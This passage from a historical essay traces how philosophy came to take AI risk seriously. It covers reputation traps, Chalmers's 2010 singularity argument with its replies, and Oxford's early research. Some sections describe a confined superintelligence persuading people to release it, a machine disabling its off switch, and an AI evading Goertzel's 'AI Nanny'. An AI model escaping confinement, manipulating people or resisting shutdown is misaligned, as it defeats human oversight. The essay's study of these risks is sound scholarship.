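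His account is mainly about money, though, and a subject can be hard to fund without being disreputable. Funders preferred projects with clear goals and a place in an established discipline, which would have made a new institute on, say, the history of measurement equally hard to fund. Oxford had accepted FHI, and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics shared offices with it. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute among the speakers. Oxford's philosophers may have found the institute odd, but this history suggests that they and the funders were more likely to find its work unfamiliar than shameful.

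### Currie on searches close to home and far away

Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science who worked at CSER, argued that the problem goes beyond any one institute. His 2018 paper, *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, distinguishes two ways of looking for an answer. In a "cold" search, people work methodically through possibilities close to what they already accept, while in a "hot" search they jump to distant ones. For over a century, for example, palaeontologists fitted every early dinosaur into one of two groups, bird-hipped or lizard-hipped. A 2017 analysis cast doubt on that division, and researchers could then consider family trees they would previously have ruled out.

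Currie thinks that modern science rewards cold searches. Researchers depend for publication and grants on their peers, who tend to approve of familiar work. Funders want to know what results to expect, which is hard to say when researchers are still exploring. Each discipline's leading journals publish work on its core topics, so work that crosses disciplines ends up in less prestigious places. Jobs are also scarce, and Currie cites a *Nature* editorial according to which only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. He also lists gossip about odd colleagues, referring to Price's reputation traps.

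Existential risks, by contrast, seem to need hot searches. The events are unprecedented, so there is hardly any data on them. They involve many interacting systems, and researchers do not know which dangers belong on the list. The subject also attracts journalists and film-makers, so its mistakes will be public. Currie concluded that the incentives of science are badly adapted to this kind of research, though he thought they might suit most other kinds well. He called his list of causes speculative and surely incomplete.

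Research from outside the study of existential risk supports part of this. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) reports quantitative evidence that scientists face a tension between safe productivity and risky innovation when they choose problems. It describes career pressure as a powerful incentive to be conservative, and recommends separating job security from productivity early in a career, as Bell Labs did. The theory is less settled. Cailin O'Connor's *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), which grew out of the 2017 workshop in Cambridge, formally models how research habits spread between laboratories. According to Currie, the model shows that cautious habits can spread under some conditions, for instance if students inherit them more reliably than bold ones. But he adds that it should make us hesitate to assume that more competition always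 makes science more cautious.

All of this is about scientists, and the argument is weaker for philosophers. A chemist with an eccentric idea needs a laboratory, a grant and assistants whose careers depend on hers, while a philosopher needs a few free months. Both face peer review, a shortage of jobs and the opinion of colleagues, and these pressures are greatest for people who do not yet have a permanent post.

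If career pressure caused much of the delay, the people who spoke up about the danger should have been secure, and on the whole they were. Chalmers was already one of the best-known philosophers of mind, Price held a Cambridge chair, Rees was an eminent astronomer, and Bostrom had a private donor. However, readers pay more attention to famous authors, so we may have forgotten the unknown ones. Career pressure also can't explain why so many other philosophers with permanent posts wrote nothing. They could have published a paper on dangerous machines at the risk of only slight embarrassment, and some of them had already defended much stranger ideas.

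### Cold fusion, and bad reputations that are deserved

Price's main example of a reputation trap, cold fusion, has done his argument some harm. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced fusion in a tabletop apparatus by loading the metal palladium with deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result and most failed, and within months cold fusion was a notorious example of bad science. Price argued that these old failures are no reason to ignore new experiments, because a source of cheap, clean energy would be so valuable that even a 5 per cent chance of one deserves serious attention. He thought cold fusion's chances were well above that, and was impressed by the reported progress of an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi.

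The biologist Jerry Coyne objected within weeks in a blog post, *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Coyne 2015). He agreed that one or two failed replications prove little, but thought there had been enough of them, together with theoretical objections, to justify cold fusion's bad name. Nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce, and Rossi would not let other scientists take his device apart. Coyne also saw "an anti-reputation trap", since the first person to confirm cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize. He added that genuine cranks far outnumber ignored Galileos.

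The dispute over Rossi ended largely in Coyne's favour. Price had bet several critics that within three years either Rossi or a Californian company, Brillouin Energy, would have fairly convincing evidence of a working device. In 2019 he conceded that Rossi had not managed it and that there was evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with his American backer, but he thought that Brillouin had probably succeeded. A few months later, researchers funded by Google reported in *Nature* that a programme across several institutions had found no evidence of cold fusion, though they could not create all the conditions that its supporters consider necessary. Even so, by the time of *Risk and Scientific Reputation* Price gave a credence of at least 80 per cent to the claims of a Japanese company, Clean Planet. Messinger and colleagues still argue that science closed the case too quickly. They admit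 that their history is "partial", both because it is incomplete and because some of them work in the field.

The Nobel Prize is a weaker incentive than Coyne supposed. A young chemist who studies cold fusion damages her reputation whether or not it is real, and can win the prize only if it is. Someone who studies a possible catastrophe may get no recognition even if the danger is real. If people heed the warning and avoid the disaster, sceptics can say it would never have happened, and if the disaster kills everyone, nobody will be left to acknowledge that the warning was right.

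Still, the example shows that Price's account lacks a way to tell a reputation trap from a deserved bad reputation. In both cases, sensible people stay away and a few enthusiasts complain of unfair treatment, so someone has to examine the subject itself. The record on dangerous machines was mixed. The forecasts had often been poor, and philosophers were entitled to hold that against the forecasters. But no laboratory had tested Good's argument and seen it fail, as laboratories had with Fleischmann and Pons's claims, and most of the objections that philosophers might have raised against it in 1990 had not yet been written down.

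Google's involvement also suggests that Price and Rees were right about how reputations change. After it became public, the European Union gave two cold fusion projects about €4 million and €5.7 million, and the official description of the first mentions Google's interest and its failure to find anything. The evidence had hardly improved, but Google's name had made it safer for others to take up the subject. This is encouraging for anyone trying to revive a neglected idea that is true, but also a little worrying, because a famous name would help a mistaken idea just as much.

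### How much the reformers' testimony can bear

Nearly everyone who has blamed reputation or incentives for the neglect had an interest in ending it. Chalmers was introducing his own paper, Price had founded a centre, Sandberg was writing a retrospective on his institute after it closed, and Currie worked at CSER on a grant from the same foundation that supported Price's project on scientific reputation. People who feel that their subject has been unfairly ignored will naturally prefer this explanation to the less flattering one, that their colleagues had considered the arguments and found them poor.

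They may still be right, and they were well placed to hear what other academics said informally about the subject. But nobody seems to have collected better evidence, such as hostile referees' reports or a survey of philosophers who had considered writing on the topic and decided against it. Some of the published record counts against the explanation. *Utilitas* published Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" in 2003, and Leslie was able to continue his career after writing a book on the end of the world. However, the record can't include articles that nervous postgraduates decided not to write, so it will always make the subject look safer than it was.

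Concern about reputation therefore seems a plausible reason why interested people without secure jobs kept quiet, but it doesn't seem to explain well why the rest of the profession was not interested.

### When the field had donors of its own

Later, the field's incentives changed direction as large donations arrived, many from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Around the end of 2021, two early-career researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, published *Democratising Risk*, which criticises the way leading scholars study existential risk. They feared that the new money had made such criticism dangerous to a career.

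Cremer said that writing the paper was the most emotionally draining work she and Kemp had ever done. They went through 28 versions and more than twenty reviewers, about half of whom they had picked in the expectation that they would disagree. They lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Senior scholars told them privately that they might lose their funding if they criticised the movement's central figures, and some tried to stop the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending donors. Others thanked them privately but said they would not have dared to write it. Cremer and Kemp felt that reviewers had demanded far more proof from them than from authors with orthodox opinions.

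Some reviewers replied that the community already welcomed criticism and held a wide range of opinions, and that the school of thought Cremer and Kemp attacked either did not dominate the field or did not exist. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, answered more warmly. He was sorry that they had had to worry about money, and offered to help fund critical work on the movement's ideas or to take proposals to others who might. His generous offer is some evidence that the fears were exaggerated, and Cremer and Kemp had admitted that they did not know whether donors would punish critics. But a critic who lives on a grant from the people she criticises still has a reason to soften her criticism, which is why Cremer wanted to break up the large funders and have researchers find money elsewhere.

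Her testimony deserves the same caution as Price's or Sandberg's, since she too was explaining why people had resisted her own work. She also describes much the same behaviour, with junior people keeping their doubts to themselves and senior people worrying about how things would look. Price's low bar for warnings can make this worse, because it puts a very heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss a danger. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to study the dangers with better methods, not to dismiss them, but critics of that kind are easily mistaken for people who deny that there is any danger.

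## Chalmers's argument of 2010 and the 26 replies to it

Chalmers was famous and had a secure post when he began to lecture on the singularity, but people still made fun of him for it. He recalled that he first thought about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University, and that he argued on Australian television in 1996 that one was possible. After the Singularity Summit of 2009, he gave talks on the subject at several universities and at the West Point military academy.

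The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard one of these talks at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York and described it on his blog, Rationally Speaking. He thought Chalmers had a bad haircut and read too much science fiction, but he also objected to the argument. As he understood it, Chalmers extrapolated from the growth of computing power without knowing what causes intelligence, refused to define his terms, and left it to others to prove him wrong. Chalmers had attached "absent defeaters" to every premise, and Pigliucci complained that this reduced the argument to "X is true unless something proves it false". He also didn't see why we couldn't just unplug the computers if dangerous machines appeared inside a simulated world.

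The post is some evidence that philosophers avoided the subject to protect their reputations. Pigliucci called the talk "precisely the sort of thing that gives philosophy a bad name", and a junior philosopher who read that would have had a reason to choose another topic. But most of his complaints were ordinary philosophical criticisms, and some may have been fair to the talk he heard. A reader who had found a recording of Chalmers on the subject replied that Chalmers did define his terms. The complaints are less fair to the paper that Chalmers published the following year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

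### The three premises

In the paper, Chalmers tried to put the argument in a form that would force anyone who rejected the conclusion to choose a premise to deny. With AI, AI+ and AI++ standing for human-level, greater-than-human and superintelligent machines, it runs:

1. AI will arrive before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI arrives, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ arrives, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
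4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Earlier writers had been much bolder. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, though he later withdrew the estimate. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. He thought hardware trends were a poor guide because the main obstacle was software, and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. So Pigliucci's complaint about extrapolating from computing power does not apply to the published argument.

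Chalmers called the first premise the equivalence premise and gave two arguments for it. One starts from the idea that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws, and that the brain is presumably no exception. If so, people should eventually be able to simulate the brain closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, which is called whole brain emulation. Since Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour, the result would count as human-level AI. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, because engineers could copy the brain's parts without understanding how they produce a mind.

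His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence much faster. An opponent can reply that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers also admitted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that many of the failed predictions had not been obviously unreasonable at the time.

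The second premise, which he called the extension premise, depends on how people build the first human-level machine. If they use an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve, they will soon be able to build a better machine. Most software is easy to improve. If a learning program reaches human level, its designers can improve the learning algorithm or train the program for longer. Biological reproduction, by contrast, produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because nobody knows how to improve it so that every child is a genius.

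Whole brain emulation has the same drawback, since copying an average brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Emulation therefore gives little direct support to the second premise, although it gives the strongest support to the first. Chalmers tried to address this by pointing out that people could run emulated brains on faster hardware, modify them, or use them to learn how thinking works. He thought it likely that one of these would lead to an extendible method.

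The third premise, the amplification premise, is Good's idea that better machines will design better machines. Chalmers noticed that it depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, on some sensible measure, and each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The forty-ninth machine will then be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no machine will be as much as 22 per cent more intelligent than those designers, however long the series continues.

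Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He replied with the example of Alan Turing, who helped design the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Compared with the whole range of possible minds, Turing's differed only modestly from the average person's. This is a reason to think that small differences in ability can have large effects among people. It is much weaker evidence that the effects stay large among machines far more capable than any person, and Chalmers claimed only a "prima facie case".

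He also rewrote the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. This version needs only an ability that improves itself, such as skill at programming, and a second ability that we care about and that grows along with the first. Machines might therefore become brilliant programmers without becoming any better at making peace or waging war. A machine that could only write better programs would threaten us far less than one that could also outmanoeuvre an army.

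### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, whether human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a shortage of energy would be a situational defeater. If people banned the research, or if the machines decided that creating successors was against their interests, that would be a motivational defeater. The definition doesn't cover a lack of that capacity. If human-level AI is beyond our abilities, the first premise is false even with the qualification "absent defeaters", so the argument is not empty in the way Pigliucci thought.

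Still, the phrase makes the conclusion weaker than it looks. Someone who expects governments to ban the research and enforce the ban can accept all four lines and still expect no superintelligence. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they asked whether the American government might try to prevent AI because of the risks. They agreed that it would not, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build AI first.

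### Proposals for a good outcome

The four lines contain nothing about what the machines would want. Chalmers discussed this in the middle of the paper, where he asked how people could make a good outcome more likely. He expected a powerful machine with the wrong values to bring disaster by our standards, even if it had no wish to hurt anyone. For example, if a machine valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, he thought we could not expect to survive in the long run.

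Chalmers saw advantages in starting from human brains, by emulating or enhancing them. The resulting minds would inherit human values, whose faults we understand fairly well. If another method produced machine intelligence first, designers would have to give the machine values, and Chalmers saw a problem with each of the obvious ways of doing this. A machine designed to fulfil our values might change them into ones that are easier to fulfil, and one that valued the same things as we do might compete with us for them. Designers can write goals directly into some programs, but if they train or breed a machine, they can only reward or select the behaviour they like.

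Chalmers wanted designers to test the machine before releasing it, whatever values they chose for it. They would create the first AI systems inside a simulated world, from which the systems could not act on ours, and study their behavior. He called the ideal a "leakproof" singularity and explained why nobody could achieve it. We have to observe the simulation to learn anything from it, and whatever we observe can influence us. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could persuade us to release it, perhaps by describing the diseases it could cure.

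The designers would therefore have to keep information from getting in as well as machines from getting out. They should not talk to the machines, give them human texts, or leave clues that somebody had built their world. Chalmers thought even this would almost certainly fail with a superintelligence, but it could work for a while with earlier and weaker machines. He also objected to simply unplugging the computers, because if the machines were conscious, this would be a form of genocide. He proposed slowing their world down instead while people decided what to do.

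In a footnote he condensed his advice into seven maxims:

1. Build AI based on humans first, if possible.
2. If not, give AI values that are friendly to humans.
3. Make the first AIs averse to creating successors.
4. Go slowly.
5. Create AI in virtual worlds.
6. Allow no "red pills", Chalmers's name (from the film *The Matrix*) for ways out of the virtual world.
7. Minimise the information that gets in.

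Most of these maxims would require developers to give something up. A machine that knows nothing about people, for instance, can't do much for them. Chalmers recognised that commercial, scientific or military competition might lead developers to ignore such constraints, but he largely set the problem aside. Companies now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so these systems begin with the information that the seventh maxim would withhold. Still, Chalmers presented the maxims as crude generalisations, and he took the main dangers seriously when few philosophers had considered them.

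### Who replied, and on what subjects

The symposium on the paper began at a party. Awret talked with Chalmers at the end of the 2010 Tucson conference, and they agreed that his talk there would suit a special issue. Awret then sought commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others, and received enough for two issues. In his reply, Chalmers counted 26 contributions and sorted 25 of them roughly by their attitude to the singularity. The first column of numbers below gives his tally. The other two count the philosophers and AI researchers he named in each group. (Two of the contributions had two authors.)

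| Attitude | Contributions | Academic philosophers | AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wholeheartedly for | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Sympathetic | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Wholly sceptical | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Not placed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"For" here means thinking a singularity likely, not wanting one. More than half of the contributors were at least sympathetic, including five of the nine philosophers. This is weak evidence about the whole profession, because the editor had invited many of the contributors, and anyone who thought the subject silly could decline. One of the five philosophers was Bostrom, who had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, and Chalmers did the sorting himself. But the symposium shows that a philosopher could get a serious hearing for the argument by 2012, at least in an interdisciplinary journal.

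Twelve of the 26 pieces were mainly about whether there would be a singularity, or AI at all. Only three were mainly about how to manage the transition, and none of the nine philosophers wrote any of these. Three of the philosophers wrote about whether the transition would happen, five about consciousness or personal identity, and one about connections with theology.

Chalmers had partly invited this, since the last part of his paper was about uploading and whether a person would survive it. He had made his name with work on consciousness, and he remarked that the journal's title might have encouraged people to write about it. Bostrom had discussed the control of superintelligence elsewhere. Even so, Chalmers had written two sections on values and confinement, and the philosophers mostly passed over them for topics they already knew.

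### The three pieces on managing the transition

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch for attempts to build anything better and prevent them until we understood the risks. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration, but he objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time anyone finishes one, somebody else will probably have a more intelligent ordinary AI that can get around it. An enormous, coordinated world project might avoid this, but a single breakaway group could undermine the project.

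The economist Robin Hanson thought that conflict between people and machines would resemble conflict between generations. Older people want to keep some control as younger ones take over, and they do so largely through contracts and law. Chalmers replied that the comparison fails if machines are vastly more powerful than we are. They might be able to take anything we could offer them, and they might see no reason to obey our courts. He noted that societies that invaded indigenous peoples often did not respect existing laws, even though both sides shared human values. Hanson's proposal might still work for machines with suitable values, but the problem of how to instil those values would remain.

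Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, examined the leakproof singularity in detail and traced it to Butler Lampson's 1973 "confinement problem" of how to stop a computer program from leaking information. He thought people should never release a superintelligent machine, even if they had reason to think it benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because he expected that somebody would eventually build an unconfined one and thought it would be better if the first were benign. According to Awret, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thought that a machine confined to a virtual environment would have greatly reduced abilities, which would make confinement safe but rather pointless.

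Hanson also thought Chalmers had added little. In the abstract of *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), he granted that highlighting the issues was valuable, but found it hard to see much value in the added analysis once one knows about simple extrapolations and standard conflicts. He also objected that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since intelligence is already growing. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect). Chalmers answered that this would add only 90 points in three centuries, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

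### The sceptics and Chalmers's answers

Chalmers thought he had only partly succeeded in getting his opponents to say which premise they rejected. Of the seven wholehearted sceptics, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky and Selmer Bringsjord engaged his arguments in detail. Three of the others, including Heylighen and the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, argued that intelligence is more than information-processing and that machines would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that he had never equated intelligence with information-processing, and that if a body and a culture are necessary, engineers can build robots and let them live among other intelligent systems.

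Bringsjord, a philosopher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, appealed to the theory of computation. Ordinary computers can solve only certain problems, however fast they run. Mathematicians can define more powerful machines that would solve some of the rest. Bringsjord argued that no ordinary machine can create one of these more powerful machines, so a series that begins with ordinary AI will never reach AI++. He also held that human minds have this greater power and AI does not, which would mean that AI could never even reach human level.

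The first argument works only if superintelligence requires the more powerful class. Chalmers pointed out that if people are in the ordinary class, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and there is no reason to think Einstein was near the top. A machine might also use some physical process that ordinary computation can't reproduce. Against the second argument, Chalmers noted that Bringsjord's commentary gave no reason to put people in the higher class. If we are there, some natural process must put us there, and engineers might exploit the same process. These answers seem right, and the first meets most of the objection, because a machine that outthinks every government is no safer if it can't solve certain problems that no person has ever solved.

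McDermott came closer to the argument's weak point when he argued that a series of improvements, each much smaller than the last, will reach a limit, as in the arithmetic above where the gain halves. Chalmers replied that he had ruled this out by definition, since each machine in his series has to beat its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. He had, but the definition doesn't ensure that anyone can build the next machine. Chalmers acknowledged that the dispute is then about the proportionality thesis. To that thesis, McDermott objected that no method can be improved without limit. Chalmers answered that his second premise needs only a small improvement, and that for the third he expected more intelligent machines to find new methods.

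Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his argument might largely depend on it. This may have been a little unfair to Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, who according to Awret argued that more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design, which the thesis denies. Chalmers instead answered Aleksander's claims that existing AI was far from human level and that designing something more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of our own minds.

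A teacher in an audience at Berkeley challenged the thesis with an analogy. A superteacher would be someone who can surpass the teaching of every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anybody expects this. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the brain eventually sets a limit. Designing machines may be different, because designers can change the machine's equivalent of the brain, but showing this requires more than Good's reasoning.

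Plotnitsky thought the brain might be too complex to emulate and evolution too complex to imitate. In response, Chalmers relied on his long timescale. He expected people to be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections by about 2100, allowed another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and "threw in" a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these estimates were "not science". They make the first premise easier to believe but less alarming, since a reader could accept that AI will arrive within three hundred years and still leave the matter to later generations. The case for starting work in 2010 depended more on his estimate for the present century.

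One of the most effective criticisms came from two sympathisers, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Bostrom, who pointed out a flaw in the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks how easily it evolves will live on a planet where it did, and may wrongly conclude that it evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that avoids this problem, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, and concluded that the argument might survive. Chalmers decided that it was probably best to give the evolutionary argument only a secondary role and to rely mainly on brain emulation.

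### Prinz, Dennett and the claim that other dangers matter more

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Prinz (2012) claimed that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little". He drew on Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that advanced beings might run so many simulations of people like us that most such people would be simulated. Prinz reasoned that if superintelligence is as likely as Chalmers thought, it has probably already arisen and created us, and that our creators would probably destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them.

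Chalmers replied that a superintelligence would probably leave most of its simulations running unwatched, as a scientist leaves a program running overnight and collects the statistics in the morning. Simulated people nobody was observing would pose little danger to their creators. Prinz also thought that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might kill us first. Chalmers readily accepted this, since such a disaster would be a defeater. His answer is consistent, but it shows that his conclusion commits him to little.

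Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, said less about machines than one might expect. He praised Chalmers's paper as beautifully organised and compared it to a mystery by Agatha Christie, but thought it was only superficially about the singularity and that its real subject was Chalmers's view of consciousness. Chalmers believed that the physical facts about the brain leave open why it is conscious. Dennett offered seven possible reasons why Chalmers held this view, and Chalmers summarised them as "faith, fame, Freud, and so on".

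According to Chalmers, Dennett made only one concrete objection to the argument about superintelligence, that any measure of intelligence we devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers answered, convincingly, that a human-centred measure would at least pick out something we care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously important. The exchange illustrates how readily philosophers moved from discussing machines to discussing minds, since two of the best-known philosophers in the field spent most of it continuing an argument they had been having since the 1990s.

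Dennett and McDermott also thought people should worry about other things, Dennett about our dependence on the internet and McDermott about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers replied that a subject can be important even if others are more so. If there were even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, it would clearly be a good idea for at least a hundred people to think hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. He conceded that this thinking might not improve the outcome, but said that nobody could judge that without doing some of it first.

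The figures are only illustrative, and the 1 per cent is the chance of a singularity, which might turn out well, not of a catastrophe. But the argument is a strong reply to anyone who wanted to leave the subject alone altogether, since a hundred people are a tiny share of the world's researchers.

### From *Singularity Hypotheses* to *Philosophical Studies*

The collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, also published in 2012, extended the debate beyond Chalmers's paper. It printed a critic's short response after some of its chapters. Hanson, for example, responded to a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute. James Moor, who had earlier sorted machines into kinds of ethical agent, and Eric Steinhart, one of the nine philosophers in the symposium, helped write the opening overview.

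Bringsjord, this time with co-authors, made a different complaint in the collection's chapter *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. An abstract for the chapter (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) compares people who expect a singularity to fideists, who hold religious beliefs on faith without argument or evidence, and adds that even believers such as Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz thought fideism little more than wishful thinking. The comparison doesn't fit Chalmers well, though it may suit people who are certain of a date or hope to live for ever. Chalmers gave arguments, and even if they fail, he wasn't relying on faith. He also named the premise that worried him most, and claimed only that human-level AI before 2100 was more likely than not.

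Dennett came to worry more about AI but never accepted Chalmers's reason for concern. In a 2015 essay, he called the singularity an urban legend and warned that people would credit mindless systems with more understanding than they have, and so trust them with tasks beyond their design. He recalled that users had already done this with Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple conversational program. He also feared that people would lose their own skills and become helpless if the machines ever stopped. In a later book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, quoted by Philosophy Break, he called a singularity possible in principle but far harder to achieve than its "cheerleaders" claimed. He feared instead that we would hand authority to machines too early.

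In 2019 Chalmers and Dennett discussed the question in public. *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* begins with Chalmers's suggestion that the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived occupy only a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. This supports his view that many possible minds are more intelligent than ours, but not the claim that anyone can reach that level.

By 2023, Dennett sounded thoroughly alarmed about AI systems that pass themselves off as people. He thought that even experts can hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person. "We're all going to be sitting ducks in the immediate future," he wrote in a warning quoted by Crooked Timber (2023). This danger does not require superintelligence or a machine with plans of its own. In this respect he was closer to Wiener, whose factory owner and generals also trusted machines too much, than to Good. A philosopher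 could therefore dismiss the singularity for good reasons and still have plenty to write about the dangers of AI, though Dennett, too, wrote most of his warnings after 2010.

The proportionality thesis eventually got something like the attention Chalmers had wanted. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Thorstad gave five reasons for thinking that an intelligence explosion would require implausibly fast and sustained growth. He then argued that neither Chalmers's paper nor Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adequately supports these growth assumptions. Thorstad disputes the step from somewhat better machines to vastly better ones, and Chalmers had conceded in 2012 that he had no knockdown argument for it.

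If Thorstad is right, the danger Good described becomes much less likely, because people would have more time to notice and correct a badly designed machine. But Chalmers argued in his reply to McDermott that a machine could still become formidable through speed and numbers, without becoming much more intelligent. He imagined a being that did in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists in the Manhattan Project had done in five years. Reaching that speed may be just as hard as producing an intelligence explosion, but slower versions are more plausible. A thousand copies of a fairly clever machine could do great harm if people had given them the wrong purpose.

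## Oxford: from a book chapter to a research programme

In 2009, the year Chalmers spoke at the Singularity Summit, Bostrom began a book about existential risk, with one chapter on artificial intelligence. Sandberg recalls that Bostrom soon found this chapter "getting out of hand", because the risks from self-improving machines were a much deeper subject than he expected. The chapter became a long research project, which Bostrom published in 2014 as a separate book, *Superintelligence*.

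By 2010 FHI's grant-funded work on human enhancement was ending. Its researchers had come to think that enhancement would matter less over the coming years than AI or global catastrophes, and the academic debate about it had settled into fixed positions. So the researchers were free to change subject just as Bostrom's chapter was growing. A study group at FHI discussed his drafts, and its members turned some of the discussions into papers.

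FHI also hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety, the study of how to design capable machines that do no serious harm. In 2010 Armstrong had written an FHI report on "utility indifference", a way to stop a machine from resisting when people want to switch it off. Suppose a machine expects to score 100 if it finishes its task and 0 if somebody switches it off first. It then has a reason to disable the switch. If its designers add a bonus of 100 for being switched off, it expects the same score either way and gains nothing by resisting. But it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working, so the method solves only part of the problem.

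### The meetings of 2011–2013

The Future of Humanity Institute held its Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford from 14 to 17 January 2011. Sandberg calls it the institute's first conference explicitly focused on AI, but its published programme opens with a day on the unity of consciousness and a day on intelligence in groups, animals and emotions. Jesse Prinz, who argued against Chalmers in the following year's symposium, spoke on both days. Philosophers could therefore come for a familiar subject and also hear about AI.

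The third day was about the future of machine intelligence. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher from Michigan, and Moshe Looks of Google discussed how the field might develop. Bostrom spoke on "the control problem", how to keep a superintelligence from acting against its makers' interests, and Yudkowsky explained why "Friendly AI" was not simple. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, described how to build general AI by combining neuroscience with machine learning.

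On the last day, a smaller group met at the Ashmolean Museum to discuss Bostrom's manuscript, which he published more than three years later. They had to read about 125 pages beforehand. The sessions covered, in order, the lead-up to an intelligence explosion, the powers a superintelligence might have, the dynamics of the explosion, and the outcome to expect by default.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2011) reported an informal poll of people at the conference. Thirty-five replied (about 41 per cent), six of whom worked mainly in philosophy. The median respondent saw an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2150. Many gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad results, so the group was not simply divided into optimists and pessimists. Philosophers' answers did not differ significantly from those of AI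 researchers, though with so few respondents only a very large difference would have shown up.

The poll also asked how likely IBM's Watson computer was to beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* four weeks later. The median estimate was 64.5 per cent, and Watson won. The respondents had thought about machine intelligence far more than most people, but were only mildly confident that Watson would win. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take all the results with "a large grain of salt".

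Müller held the first PT-AI conference in Thessaloniki that October. He taught philosophy there at Anatolia College and had a fellowship at Oxford, whose programme on future technology co-sponsored the conference. Müller (2011) counted 52 speakers, chosen by double-blind review, in *Report for "The Reasoner"*, a short account for a philosophy newsletter. Dreyfus opened with his warning about first steps. James Moor closed by warning of a "last step fallacy", the mistake of refusing to start on robot ethics because nobody knows whether a fully responsible machine is possible.

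Most of the discussion was about cognitive science, especially what should replace the idea that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. But Müller also noticed "a move towards respectability" for discussion of the singularity, and named Dreyfus, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yampolskiy. Since Müller had organised the conference and invited Bostrom, he was partly describing his own work. Still, Dreyfus, who thought the singularity was a kind of religion, was now arguing about it at an academic conference with people who took it seriously.

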